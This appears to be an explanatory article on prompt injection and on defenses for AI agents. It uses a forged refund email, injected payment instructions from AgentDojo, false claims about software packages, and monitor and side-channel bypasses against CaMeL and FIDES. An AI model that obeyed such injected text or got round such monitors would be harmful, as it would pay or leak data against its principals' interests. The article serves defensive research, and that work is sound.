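# Fixed external rules or learned judgment: how an AI agent should decide which inputs to trust

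## What it means for an agent to trust an input

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions such as sending email, running code or making payments, often over many steps that nobody checks individually. It should follow the instructions of its principals, who are usually the company that developed the model, the operator that built a product on it, and the user. But much of what an agent reads comes from other people, through web pages, incoming emails, shared files and the results of tool calls. These inputs are untrusted because anyone may have written them. Engineers can decide in advance how far they may influence the agent, using fixed rules in the software around the model, or they can train the model to weigh its sources as it works.

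Suppose a manager has an email assistant that can also pay refunds. Someone emails to request a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) use this example in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* to challenge the usual description of attacks on agents as instructions hidden in data. The sender asks for the money openly, as in any refund request, and the assistant needs to find out whether the department head really approved it.

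The email has no authority, meaning standing to direct what the agent does, because the traveller who sent it is not one of the assistant's principals. Its credibility, meaning how far the agent should believe it, is a separate question that can remain open even when authority is clear. Suppose the manager has told the assistant to pay any refund that the department head has approved. That instruction supplies all the authority needed, and the email matters only as evidence of the approval. If the email's claim is true, the manager wants the refund paid. An assistant that disregards everything in outside email will never pay on a forged approval, but it will also refuse honest travellers. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian raise this as an objection to defenses that cut the agent off from external content.

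Developers have explicit schemes for authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a chain of command that gives every instruction an authority level, which sets the order of priority when OpenAI, a developer and a user want different things. This ranking does not obviously apply to sentences that contain no instruction.

A false statement can mislead an agent even when the text contains no instructions. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) gave an agent a choice between two software packages, in 72 different pairs. In each pair, one publisher's description of its own package included a false statement about the rival, for example that its developers had stopped work on it. The agent picked the package whose publisher had made the false claim all 72 times. When the entry carried a valid digital signature, the agent still picked that package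 69 times, and in half of the replies it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. The signature proved only who had published the package, which nobody disputed. The effect depends heavily on the model. Across thirteen further agents, the attack worked in about half of all decisions, and on some it never worked.

The same remedy applies to the refund. A publisher may describe its own package but should not announce that someone else's has been discontinued, and a registry can check who owns a package without finding out whether the claim is true. Likewise, the traveller should not be the one to declare the refund approved. If the company keeps a record of approvals that only department heads can write to, software can check that record instead of relying on how convincing the email sounds.

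Without such a record, the agent may have nothing to check an input against. *ARGUS* (2026) presents a defense that audits whether each action follows from the documents the agent has read, and includes a case the defense can't catch, in which the payment does follow from an invoice but the invoice is forged. Software that scans the text for signs of attack does no better. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in only one clause, with one email in each pair claiming prior authorization. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's classifier for spotting injected text, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The evidence that would settle whether an approval is real lies outside the email, where the classifiers can't check it.

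### One stream of tokens

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that a typical agent runs. The developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, go into the model's context along with the user's request. The model writes a tool call, such as a search of the inbox. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the context, which the model then uses to write its next call. Separators mark where one input ends and another begins, but the model still processes the whole context as one sequence of tokens (words and word fragments), and an untrusted input can imitate a trusted one.

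For the refund, that sequence contains the operator's instructions, the manager's request and the traveller's email, and the model predicts a continuation from all of it at once. The model is useful because it follows instructions in text, but it cannot reliably identify whose instructions they are. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, attributes this to everything being "glued together into a sequence of tokens". In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by placing text in an untrusted input to make the agent do what its principals did not ask for.

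Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, took it from SQL injection. SQL is a language in which programs query databases. A careless website builds its query by pasting a visitor's text into a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL into a name field can get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with blanks in it, the database works out the command's structure, and whatever fills the blanks can only be a value. If a visitor types SQL into the name field, the database stores it as text and doesn't run it.

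In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns security professionals not to expect the fix for SQL injection to work for prompt injection. A database engine handles commands and values differently, but a language model only predicts the next token, so it has no separate slot for data. Developers can mark which text is data and train the model to respect the marks, which makes an attack less likely to work but doesn't rule it out.

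Even stating the separation between instructions and data is difficult in ordinary language. SQL's formal grammar gives each symbol a role, but English reserves no grammatical form for orders. "The department head has approved this" can be a report, a permission or a nudge, depending on the reader and their job. People also want agents to take direction from the material they read. A user may tell an agent to follow a configuration file, or to choose between two actions depending on whether a web page is in English. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks, and a defense that removes all direction from the data will break them.

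David C prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program with privileges that somebody with fewer privileges misuses. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to use deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software that applies fixed rules, to limit what the system can do. The post also includes a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This rule is safe but rather awkward for the refund email. A traveller cannot issue refunds, so an assistant that has just read the traveller's email cannot either, and somebody else has to issue the refund.

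Under Willison's test, an agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An ordinary email assistant meets all three conditions because its inbox is private, strangers can write to it and it can reply. Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely. The test concerns data theft, but the refund email is an attempt to get money, and untrusted content and a payment tool are enough for that.

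### Rules around the model and judgment inside it

An external constraint is a rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model, so it holds whatever the model decides. Examples include allowlists, sandboxes, integrity checks and policy gates. Learned source judgment is something developers train into the model itself, for instance with many examples of attacks paired with the response they want.

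| Mechanism | What it is | What it does with the refund email |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allowlist | A list of the only sites, tools or senders an agent may use | Lets the email through only if the sender is on the list. A listed colleague can still lie. |
| Sandbox | An enclosed computing environment that limits which files and networks an agent's code can reach | Keeps code from an attachment away from company files. A refund through the normal payment tool is outside its scope. |
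| Integrity check | A test, such as a digital signature or a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the data), that data come from a stated source and are unaltered | Confirms that the approval came from the department head, provided the head signed it. |
| Policy gate | Software that checks each proposed action against a written policy and allows or blocks it | Blocks a payment over the limit, or holds it until the manager confirms. |
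| Learned source judgment | A model's trained tendency to give inputs different weight according to their source and context | The model may pick up that only the traveller vouches for the approval, and ask the department head. It may also just pay. |

More elaborate constraints use provenance labels, which record where a piece of data came from and are carried over to anything the agent computes from it.

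Several constraints can guard the same agent. Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, built a demonstration agent that handles refunds for an online shop. They call an instruction in the system prompt never to refund more than the order total a "soft constraint", because a prompt injection can get around it. So they made the agent sign every entry it writes to the database, ran its code in a sandbox with no network connection, and put a gate with fixed rules in front of the model and the database. The gate stops a $10,000 refund on a $149 order, but it would pass a $149 refund for goods that had arrived in perfect condition. The signature on that entry would show which agent wrote it, but not whether the customer deserved the money.

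*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) presents a common view, that fixed rules are easier to verify than a model's judgment but adapt less well to context. Its example of a policy gate blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. Engineers can test such a rule and auditors can read it, but the people who write the policy cannot foresee every situation. Sending an email after reading a document, for example, may be exactly what the user asked for or a theft of data, and a simple fixed rule treats both the same. Model judgment can take the context into account and makes attacks harder, but it is hard to audit, comes without guarantees and can fail unpredictably. The paper therefore recommends using both. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in agent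 design, where letting an agent read a wider range of outside data allows it to do more but also gives attackers more openings.

Engineers may verify a rule completely and still find that it checks the wrong thing. Louck and colleagues give the case of a user who says only "add one dependency", leaving the agent to choose the package. A rule about where the package's name may come from can either require the user to supply it, which prevents the agent from doing the job, or accept names from the catalogue, which lets in the attacker's package. A gate on refunds has the same problem if approvals reach it only by email. Flexible judgment can fail too, as it did when the model took a signature as grounds for believing a false claim. Developers are still asking for more of it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, calls for models that can "exercise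 good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

As agents take on more work, people need to be able to audit their decisions about trust more easily. A manager can check one refund by phoning the department head. But an agent that handles ten thousand messages decides whether to trust each one, and a manager who had to confirm every decision would gain nothing from using the agent. Methods of supervising AI systems whose work is too abundant or too difficult for people to check directly are called scalable oversight. People can examine a fixed rule once, before it goes into service, but to examine a model's judgment they have to sample its decisions or find another check that keeps up with the volume.

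### Measuring attacks and finished work

The basic measure of security is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. An agent that refuses every task has a rate of zero, so the rate means little without a second number, the share of tasks the agent completes.

Many researchers take both numbers from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated workplaces with working tools. A user task might be to pay the bill in a certain file, and an attacker's goal might be to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The attacker's text sits where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker's goal in the same environment. The office environment, with email, calendar and cloud drive,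 has 40 user tasks and 6 attacker's goals, which makes 240 cases. Slack adds 105, travel booking 140 and banking 144, for a total of 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. Researchers have since extended the benchmark, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of combinations at over 900.

Debenedetti and colleagues use fixed code to judge each case by checking what changed in the environment, such as whether money moved. They avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They count completed tasks both with and without an attack. Under attack, a task counts only if the agent finishes it without harmful side effects. A low attack success rate can also be a sign of incompetence. Among the 2024 models they tested, the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack, perhaps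 because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even after falling for the injection.

AgentDojo's attacks are instructions, so it mainly tests authority. An agent could score perfectly on it and still pay every traveller who mentions an approval. Wang and colleagues add that existing benchmarks mostly contain tasks fully specified by the user's prompt, which makes any defense that works by ignoring what the agent reads look better than it is. It is also uncertain how far comparisons between models hold under other conditions. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) examines this with 13 models, using AgentDojo and two attack surfaces, or places where an attacker's text can enter.

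A fixed list of attacks is also a weak test because, as Debenedetti and colleagues point out, it is easy to build a defense that stops any particular attack and little else. A harder test is an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and revises the attack against it. If the attacker gets through, the defense is breakable, but even if the attacker fails, someone with more time or a better idea might still succeed. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed used automated search to improve the attack text, while researchers still tested defenses mainly against templates.

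A proof covers every input, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, but only for the property proved and only if its assumptions hold. For example, a proof that no outside email can change the account a refund goes to would not show whether the traveller is lying about the approval.

Incident reports show that attacks work on products people use. Willison lists cases from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub and GitLab in mid-2025, many of them demonstrations by security researchers. These reports can't be used to calculate how often attacks succeed, because nobody counts the failed attempts. Willison reports that vendors usually responded by closing the route by which data could leave, which stops the theft even if the model still follows the attacker's instruction.

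## What can be proved about external constraints

A proof about an external constraint covers only what the constraint checks, which is usually narrow. If an allowlist limits the refund assistant to certain accounts, no email can make it send money to any other account, but the list doesn't limit how much the assistant pays, how often or why. A sandbox contains malware and coding errors well, but as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, it doesn't prevent misuse of functions the agent is allowed to use, such as the payment tool. A valid signature proves that the exact text of an approval was signed with the department head's key, but it doesn't rule out that somebody stole the key or that the head approved the wrong claim.

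None of these checks proves that content is true or harmless. Proofs about agents mostly concern where data can go and which actions it can influence. They build on computer security research from the 1970s.

### Monitors, integrity levels and labels

In 1972 James Anderson described the reference monitor, software that checks every access a program attempts against a policy. The monitor must be impossible to bypass, impossible to tamper with, and small enough for people to verify. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) uses these three requirements as a checklist for agent defenses. An agent can bypass a gate on its payment tool if it can also open the bank's website in a browser. If a language model writes the gate's policy, people will struggle to verify the result, even if the gate's own code is short.

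Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model gives every program and every piece of data an integrity level. In the version that suits agents, a program that reads data below its level drops to the level of that data, and no program may write to anything above its level. The refund assistant starts at the manager's level but drops to the traveller's level when it reads the traveller's email, and can then no longer make payments. Willison and Bista's rule of thumb about privileges is much the same and has the same drawback.

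Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model replaces the single scale of levels with labels that engineers can define more freely. An ordering of the labels determines which way data may flow. Any two labels have a join, the lowest label at or above both, and anything a program computes from two pieces of data gets the join of their labels.

### Noninterference

The strictest goal for integrity labels is noninterference. Let t stand for everything trusted that the agent takes in, such as the manager's request, u for everything untrusted, and A(t, u) for the list of consequential actions that follow, such as payments. The agent has noninterference if

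A(t, u) = A(t, u′) for every t and every pair u and u′.

An external constraint can guarantee that two runs of an agent that differ only in untrusted data produce the same consequential actions, so an attacker who controls that data can't affect those actions by changing it. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, a realistic version of this guarantee compares the probabilities of the actions instead of the actions themselves.

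Useful agents violate this on purpose. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The user wants the payment to depend on what the email says, so different emails should lead to different payments. But the user doesn't want the email to determine which steps the agent takes, for example by adding a second payment. Designers can try to let untrusted data supply some of the values while keeping it from influencing the choice of steps.

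### CaMeL and the two-model pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the agent between two models. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, and the privileged model refers to them by name, so it can pass them on without reading them.

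The pattern influenced CaMeL, which Debenedetti published in 2025 with colleagues at Google DeepMind. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years with little progress towards a robust solution. In CaMeL the privileged model writes out its whole plan as a program. If the manager asks the assistant to refund the traveller the amount in their latest email, the program might look like this:

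```
email  = get_last_email(sender="traveller")
amount = ask_quarantined("How much does this email ask for?", email)
send_money(recipient="traveller", amount=amount)
```

The privileged model writes this program in a cut-down version of Python, using only the manager's request, so nothing in the email can add, remove or reorder a line. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When the email arrives, the interpreter tags it with its source and the people who may read it. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an amount. An injection that takes over this model can only produce a wrong answer, because the model has no tools. The interpreter then gives the amount the same tags as the email.

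Before the last line runs, a policy function checks the tool, its arguments and their tags. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it as a Python function that returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason. The interpreter can also prompt the user to confirm, according to TechSpot.

An instruction in an email to forward the whole inbox has no effect here, because the program has no code that forwards email. An attacker can still affect the amount, and protection against that depends on how good the policy is.

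The fixed program also makes CaMeL rigid. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to plot last week's sales using data from a billing service whose address has changed. A useful agent would look up the new address in the documentation, but a program fixed in advance can only repeat the failed call. The privileged model could write in branches for likely errors, but an attacker who controls the error message could then choose which branch runs.

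CaMeL applies its policy to one call at a time, using the information available at that point. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so engineers can check a plan before it runs.

### FIDES and its labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach with FIDES, a system from Microsoft. FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model picks each tool call after getting the result of the last one, but controls which results the model can read. Every piece of data carries an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a list of the people who may read it.

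When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either of them was, and only people on both lists may read it. Suppose the assistant drafts a reply using the traveller's email and the company's internal refund limits:

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traveller's email | Untrusted | Traveller, manager |
| Internal refund limits | Trusted | Manager, department head |
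| Draft reply based on both | Untrusted | Manager |

Only the manager is on both lists. Costa and colleagues' confidentiality policy allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is a permitted reader, so the software blocks this reply to the traveller, who might otherwise learn the limits. A separate policy for consequential actions allows a tool call only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted.

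The policy on consequential actions would stop most useful work if it were applied to an ordinary agent. As soon as the model reads one untrusted email, its whole conversation becomes untrusted, and so does every call it chooses afterwards. FIDES avoids this by hiding data from the model. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the conversation has, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so the conversation keeps its label. If the model later passes the variable to a tool, the software fills in the contents together with their original label.

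For the refund, the model would see that an email had arrived but not its contents. It could use an isolated second model to extract the amount into another untrusted variable, then pass that variable to the payment tool. The choice of tool and the recipient would be trusted because both come from the manager's request, but the amount would not, so the strict policy would block the payment. Costa and colleagues also describe a looser kind of policy for sending messages, which requires a trusted recipient but accepts untrusted content. A company that wrote its payment policy this way would let the traveller set the amount.

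The model can inspect a variable, but its conversation then takes on the variable's label, and the strict policy blocks consequential calls from then on. This is awkward when the next step depends on an email's contents, as when the user wants a calendar entry only if somebody has asked for a meeting. Costa and colleagues suggest limiting the isolated model's output to yes or no and recording the output's type in its label. A policy could then allow an untrusted yes or no but reject untrusted free text, since a single bit is unlikely to carry an injection.

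That argument is about how much information an attacker can send, but one bit is enough to change some decisions. If the assistant asks the isolated model whether the email reports an approval, the traveller controls the answer. Costa and colleagues left this option out of the version they tested.

Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of label tracking satisfies explicit secrecy, a property weaker than noninterference. For any fixed sequence of tool calls the agent might make, if two databases agree on everything public before the calls, they must also agree on everything public afterwards. Secret data therefore can't flow directly into public places, but someone who can see which calls the agent made may still infer a secret from the agent's choice. The researchers settled for this weaker property because full noninterference would in effect forbid the agent from writing anywhere public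 once it had used a tool that might read secrets. Their proof also assumes that the model is deterministic.

### Information in the steps an agent takes

A side channel is an indirect route by which information escapes. Narisetty and colleagues report that Debenedetti's team themselves demonstrated two in CaMeL and concluded that the system is vulnerable to them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains why such leaks are hard to prevent. Suppose a secret determines whether a program changes a certain variable. If the program leaves the variable alone, an interpreter that labels data only as lines run won't label the variable secret, but anyone who sees the unchanged value can work out what the secret was. Researchers knew of this problem in the 1970s.

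Garby and colleagues found another leak where CaMeL's tracking ends. When the policy blocks a program, ordinary code outside the interpreter tries again. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. The retries matter because they let an attacker collect many bits instead of one.

CaMeL had no theorem to rule such things out, and its designers called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby and colleagues give a theorem for LLMbda, a small programming language they designed for agents. Every value carries a label, and so does the conversation with the model. If a step that depends on a secret would write to a conversation that isn't labelled secret, the program stops.

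The theorem is a form of noninterference that makes an exception for whether a run finishes. Take two starting points that differ only in data an observer can't see, and let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities that they lead to a visible outcome q. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the chance that the run never finishes. The theorem guarantees a single set of probabilities ω, adding up to at most 1, with

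μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every outcome q.

The gap between μ and ν, measured as half the sum of their absolute differences, is therefore at most the average of the two runs' chances of not finishing. If one run fails to finish 2% of the time and the other 4%, the gap is at most 0.03. If both always finish, each visible outcome has the same probability in both runs.

For integrity, this means attackers can't influence any result that lacks an untrusted label, except by stopping the program. The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes during the run. Garby and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language. The interpreter they verified is also the software that calls the model.

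The refund amount still comes from an email, so it is still labeled untrusted. To use it in a payment that requires trusted data, the program has to endorse it by raising its integrity label with an explicit command. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing data this way preserves the guarantee for secrets. The theorem doesn't cover whether a particular endorsement is justified, but an auditor can find every endorsement in the program.

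### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Dongol looks for a guarantee that an agent can meet while still paying invoices. Dongol compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor. The reference agent reads untrusted text as data but never follows instructions in it. The real agent has relative integrity if, for anything an attacker can make it do, there is some untrusted text that would lead the reference agent to do the same, given the same trusted inputs.

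In the invoice example, suppose the invoice contains an instruction to pay Mallory £1,000 as well. An agent that obeys makes two payments. The reference agent never makes two, so the real agent lacks relative integrity. The same is true if the real agent obeys an instruction to delete Bob's email. But obeying an instruction to change the payee to Mallory doesn't violate relative integrity, because the reference agent would make the same payment if the invoice simply named Mallory as the payee. Relative integrity therefore gives no protection against a forged invoice.

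The definition covers the order of events as well as the actions. Suppose a user's cancellation would normally arrive after the payment, but an injection delays the payment until after the cancellation. The payment and the trusted inputs are the same, but a reference agent that honours cancellations could not produce that sequence. Dongol also excludes ordinary bugs. An agent that always pays Mallory, regardless of the invoice, is faulty, but no attacker is exploiting it.

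Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, applies the same comparison to leaks. An agent passes if injections don't let an attacker tell apart any secrets that the reference agent would keep indistinguishable. Across the two papers, Dongol uses a proof checker to establish which common defenses meet each standard, on small models of agents:

| Constraint | Prevents added leaks | Prevents added actions | Reason |
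| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withdraw risky tools by the first untrusted read | Yes | Yes | The monitor denies every injected call, along with the agent's own later calls to those tools |
| Withdraw them later | No | No | An injection can act first |
| Allow only one fixed web address, with no data attached | Yes | No | An injection can trigger a visit that the plan doesn't include |
| Two models, without provenance labels | No | Yes | The quarantined model can slip private notes into a reply that the agent was going to send anyway |
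| Two models, with provenance labels | Yes | Yes | The monitor refuses to send answers that draw on secrets |
| User approves use of a tool | No | No | An injected message can use the approval |
| User approves the exact message | Yes | Yes | An injected message gets through only if it matches the approved one |

Dongol proves a much more general result about withdrawing tools, which holds for every plan. The monitor must permanently withdraw, no later than the first untrusted read, all the tools an injection could call. The model may obey any injection it reads, as long as each injection makes a single tool call and the times at which the model obeys don't depend on secrets. Defenses that rely on the model's cooperation can't pass such a worst-case test. One example is spotlighting, which marks untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it.

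An agent with no tools cannot pay bills. Narrower constraints can preserve more of the agent's work but provide weaker guarantees. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, a bill contains an injected instruction to pay the attacker as well. If payments are limited to the user's known billers, the agent can still pay the bill, but no injection can make it pay an account off the list. An injection could still make it pay a listed biller twice.

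An agent can also pass both tests and remain easy to fool. Dongol's example is a support desk that sends order details if a model decides that an email contains the customer's credential. An attacker writes "you have verified me" and the model accepts it. The desk does nothing that the reference agent couldn't do, since an honest customer with the right credential would get the same reply. But the attacker can use the same email to get any customer's order details.

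Dongol therefore defines a stricter property, relative robustness, which requires the reference agent to reproduce each leak together with the actions that accompany it. The support desk has this property exactly when the model accepts no email for two different valid credentials. Nobody can predict whether a language model will meet that condition, so Dongol has the model only extract the credential from the email and uses ordinary code to compare it with the stored one. Similarly, the refund assistant's model could extract only a claim number, which code would then check against the company's record of approvals.

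### Labels, policies and the user's own text

All these proofs assume the initial labels are correct. Narisetty and colleagues argue that real deployments will fail at assigning these labels, because somebody has to decide which email header, which part of a document or which other agent to trust. They add that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. When Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. That gave them a clear baseline, but a company deploying an agent doesn't have a list of the attacks its agent will face.

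The user's own text is a particular weak point. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* treats user messages, the models and tool descriptions as trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) makes a similar assumption about the user, the planning model and tool code, and attributes it to earlier systems including CaMeL. But users sometimes paste other people's text into their messages. If the manager copies the traveller's email into a message to the assistant, the whole email gets the manager's label, and the software correctly enforces its rules on text that is wrongly labelled.

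Proofs also depend on how engineers build the system around the model. Dongol lists seven assumptions, including that every tool call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor. Attackers must be unable to write to trusted sources, so a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders doesn't qualify as trusted. Starting a new session must clear everything the model retains from earlier untrusted text. An agent with long-term memory can break this condition, and one with an unmonitored browser can bypass the monitor.

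The policy may be wrong even if the labels are correct and the monitor is sound. Xiang and colleagues show this with CaMeL's policy for send_money, the payment tool in AgentDojo. Roughly, the policy allows a transfer only if the user alone supplied the recipient and the recipient is allowed to see all the details of the call. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the payee's details come from the bill rather than the user, so the policy blocks a payment the user wants.

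Suppose the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet he bought at a certain shop. The recipient is legitimate because the user named Joe. The agent looks up the price on the web, where an injected instruction inflates the amount, and the policy allows the transfer because it doesn't restrict where the amount comes from.

An engineer could require a trusted amount as well, but the agent could then never pay a price it had looked up, even on an honest page. Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks already halves its performance on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Dongol's relative integrity doesn't solve this problem either, because the reference agent would also take the price from the web page. An attacker who publishes a false price therefore gets the same payment without any injection. Xiang and colleagues conclude that policies often have to change with the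 task and with what the agent learns while doing it. Untrusted data can then influence the policy itself.

External constraints also don't stop misleading text, which CaMeL's stated goals explicitly exclude. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the isolated model return an empty summary. The agent still calls the right tools in the right order, but the user gets a blank message. They note that a stricter policy could require the message's content to be trusted too, but it would then block every summary of outside email. A false summary is worse than an empty one. If the manager reads in it that the department head has approved the refund and then confirms the payment, the software will let the payment through because the confirmation is genuine.

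## A proved limit on both rules and judgment

Software that enforces its labels perfectly can still make a payment on a forged approval. A model that reads the email closely may do no better, because a forgery can match a genuine request word for word. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (May 2026), Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that this problem has no complete solution, and support this with a short proof. If a genuine request and an attack still look identical to the agent after all its checks, the chance that it carries out the attack and the chance that it blocks the genuine request add up to 1. The agent can therefore lower one only by raising the other.

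### Contextual integrity

The argument starts from a theory of privacy. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) proposed that whoever gathers or passes on information should follow the norms of the context it belongs to. In this theory, privacy doesn't require secrecy. Patients lose no privacy by telling doctors about their symptoms, but a doctor who told a patient's employer would break the norms of healthcare.

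*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) uses five parameters to state such a norm fully: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information may pass). In one example, a US health privacy rule lets an organisation show patients their psychotherapy notes only if their psychiatrist has approved. The organisation is the sender, the patient is both recipient and subject, the notes are the type of information, and the psychiatrist's approval is the transmission principle.

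Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same parameters to what an agent does. Many attacks, in their account, supply a false value for one parameter, chosen so that the action would be appropriate if the value were true. They illustrate this with an assistant that books travel and insurance by negotiating with other agents:

| Parameter | In the refund | False value in the travel example |
| --- | --- | --- |
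| Sender | The traveller who asks for it | A requirement supposedly comes from a diving operator's insurance partner, which may not exist |
| Recipient | The account that gets the money | A "payments partner" turns out to be an undisclosed third company |
| Subject | The traveller whose trip it was | The user's spouse becomes a co-signatory without being consulted |
| Type | Repayment of travel costs | A "quoted rate" presented as a free hold is really a non-refundable deposit |
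| Transmission principle | The department head's approval | A demand is "standard protocol in Greece" |

An attacker can also leave the parameters unchanged and try to change the agent's view of what is appropriate. Nissenbaum judges norms by the interests of the people affected, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the context, and an email can appeal to any of these. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and the account is at risk. The user would want the agent to confirm if this were true, but an attacker could make up the same story to get the agent to confirm.

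### The theorem and its proof

Let w be the true state of the world, which the agent can't see directly. The agent has some procedure for checking claims and a limited budget for using it. When it has finished checking, it holds two kinds of information:

- Verified evidence, z(w), is whatever the checks have established, such as an entry in the company's record of approvals.
- Unverified information, u(w), is everything else the agent has received, such as the email's own account of the approval.

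A policy gives the probability p(z, u) that the agent takes a particular action, such as paying the refund, when it holds z and u. "Policy" here means any way of deciding, including a written rule, a language model or a person, so it is broader than in "policy gate".

Two states form an indistinguishable pair if z and u are the same in both, but the action is appropriate in one and inappropriate in the other. In the first state the department head approved the refund. In the second the head did not, and an attacker has sent the email that an honest traveller would have sent, without contradicting anything the agent has verified. For any such pair and any policy,

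P(act in the attack) + P(block in the legitimate case) = 1.

In the proof, the agent has the same z and u in both states, so it acts with the same probability p in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − p, and these probabilities add up to 1.

An assistant that pays 30% of the time on such emails will pay 30% of the forged requests and refuse 70% of the genuine ones. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. A larger model or better training doesn't help, because the proof doesn't depend on how the agent arrives at its probability of paying. Even an agent that separated instructions from data perfectly would face the same choice, since the refund email contains no disguised instruction.

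*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a different impossibility result about AI defenses, one that depends on the geometry of the space of prompts. It concerns wrappers, which are programs that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. If the space of prompts is connected, and a wrapper leaves every safe prompt alone and changes its output only gradually as the prompt changes, then it must let through some prompt on the boundary of what is safe. This result doesn't apply to a system that can reject prompts outright, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's does, because it counts rejecting a genuine request as an error.

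*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) derives limits from computability theory. Some rules about a model's outputs are undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly settle every case. For such a rule, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. This result doesn't affect a cap on refunds, which a program can check by comparing two numbers. The forged approval is hard instead because the agent lacks a fact that no computation on the email can supply.

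### Choosing between the two errors

The theorem leaves p open, and the best value depends on what each error costs. In an invented example, one in 1,000 refund emails of this kind is forged. Paying a forged one costs the company $50,000, while paying a genuine one saves $20 in staff time. Withholding payment brings no gain or loss.

Paying has an expected gain of 0.999 × $20 = $19.98 per email and an expected loss of 0.001 × $50,000 = $50. The company would lose an average of $30.02 per email by paying, so it does better to withhold every payment, even though 999 of the 1,000 senders are honest. Paying at random half the time would only halve the loss. Paying is better than withholding only if fewer than about 1 in 2,500 emails are forged, and attackers who found out that the assistant paid would presumably send more forgeries.

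Now suppose that the assistant can have someone call the department head for $5, and that the answer is always right. Over 1,000 emails, the three ways of handling them come out as follows:

| Rule | Gain from genuine refunds | Loss to the forgery | Cost of calls | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay all | $19,980 | $50,000 | $0 | −$30,020 |
| Withhold all | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Call about each, pay if confirmed | $19,980 | $0 | $5,000 | +$14,980 |

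The call gives the agent a piece of verified evidence that differs between the two states, so they no longer form an indistinguishable pair.

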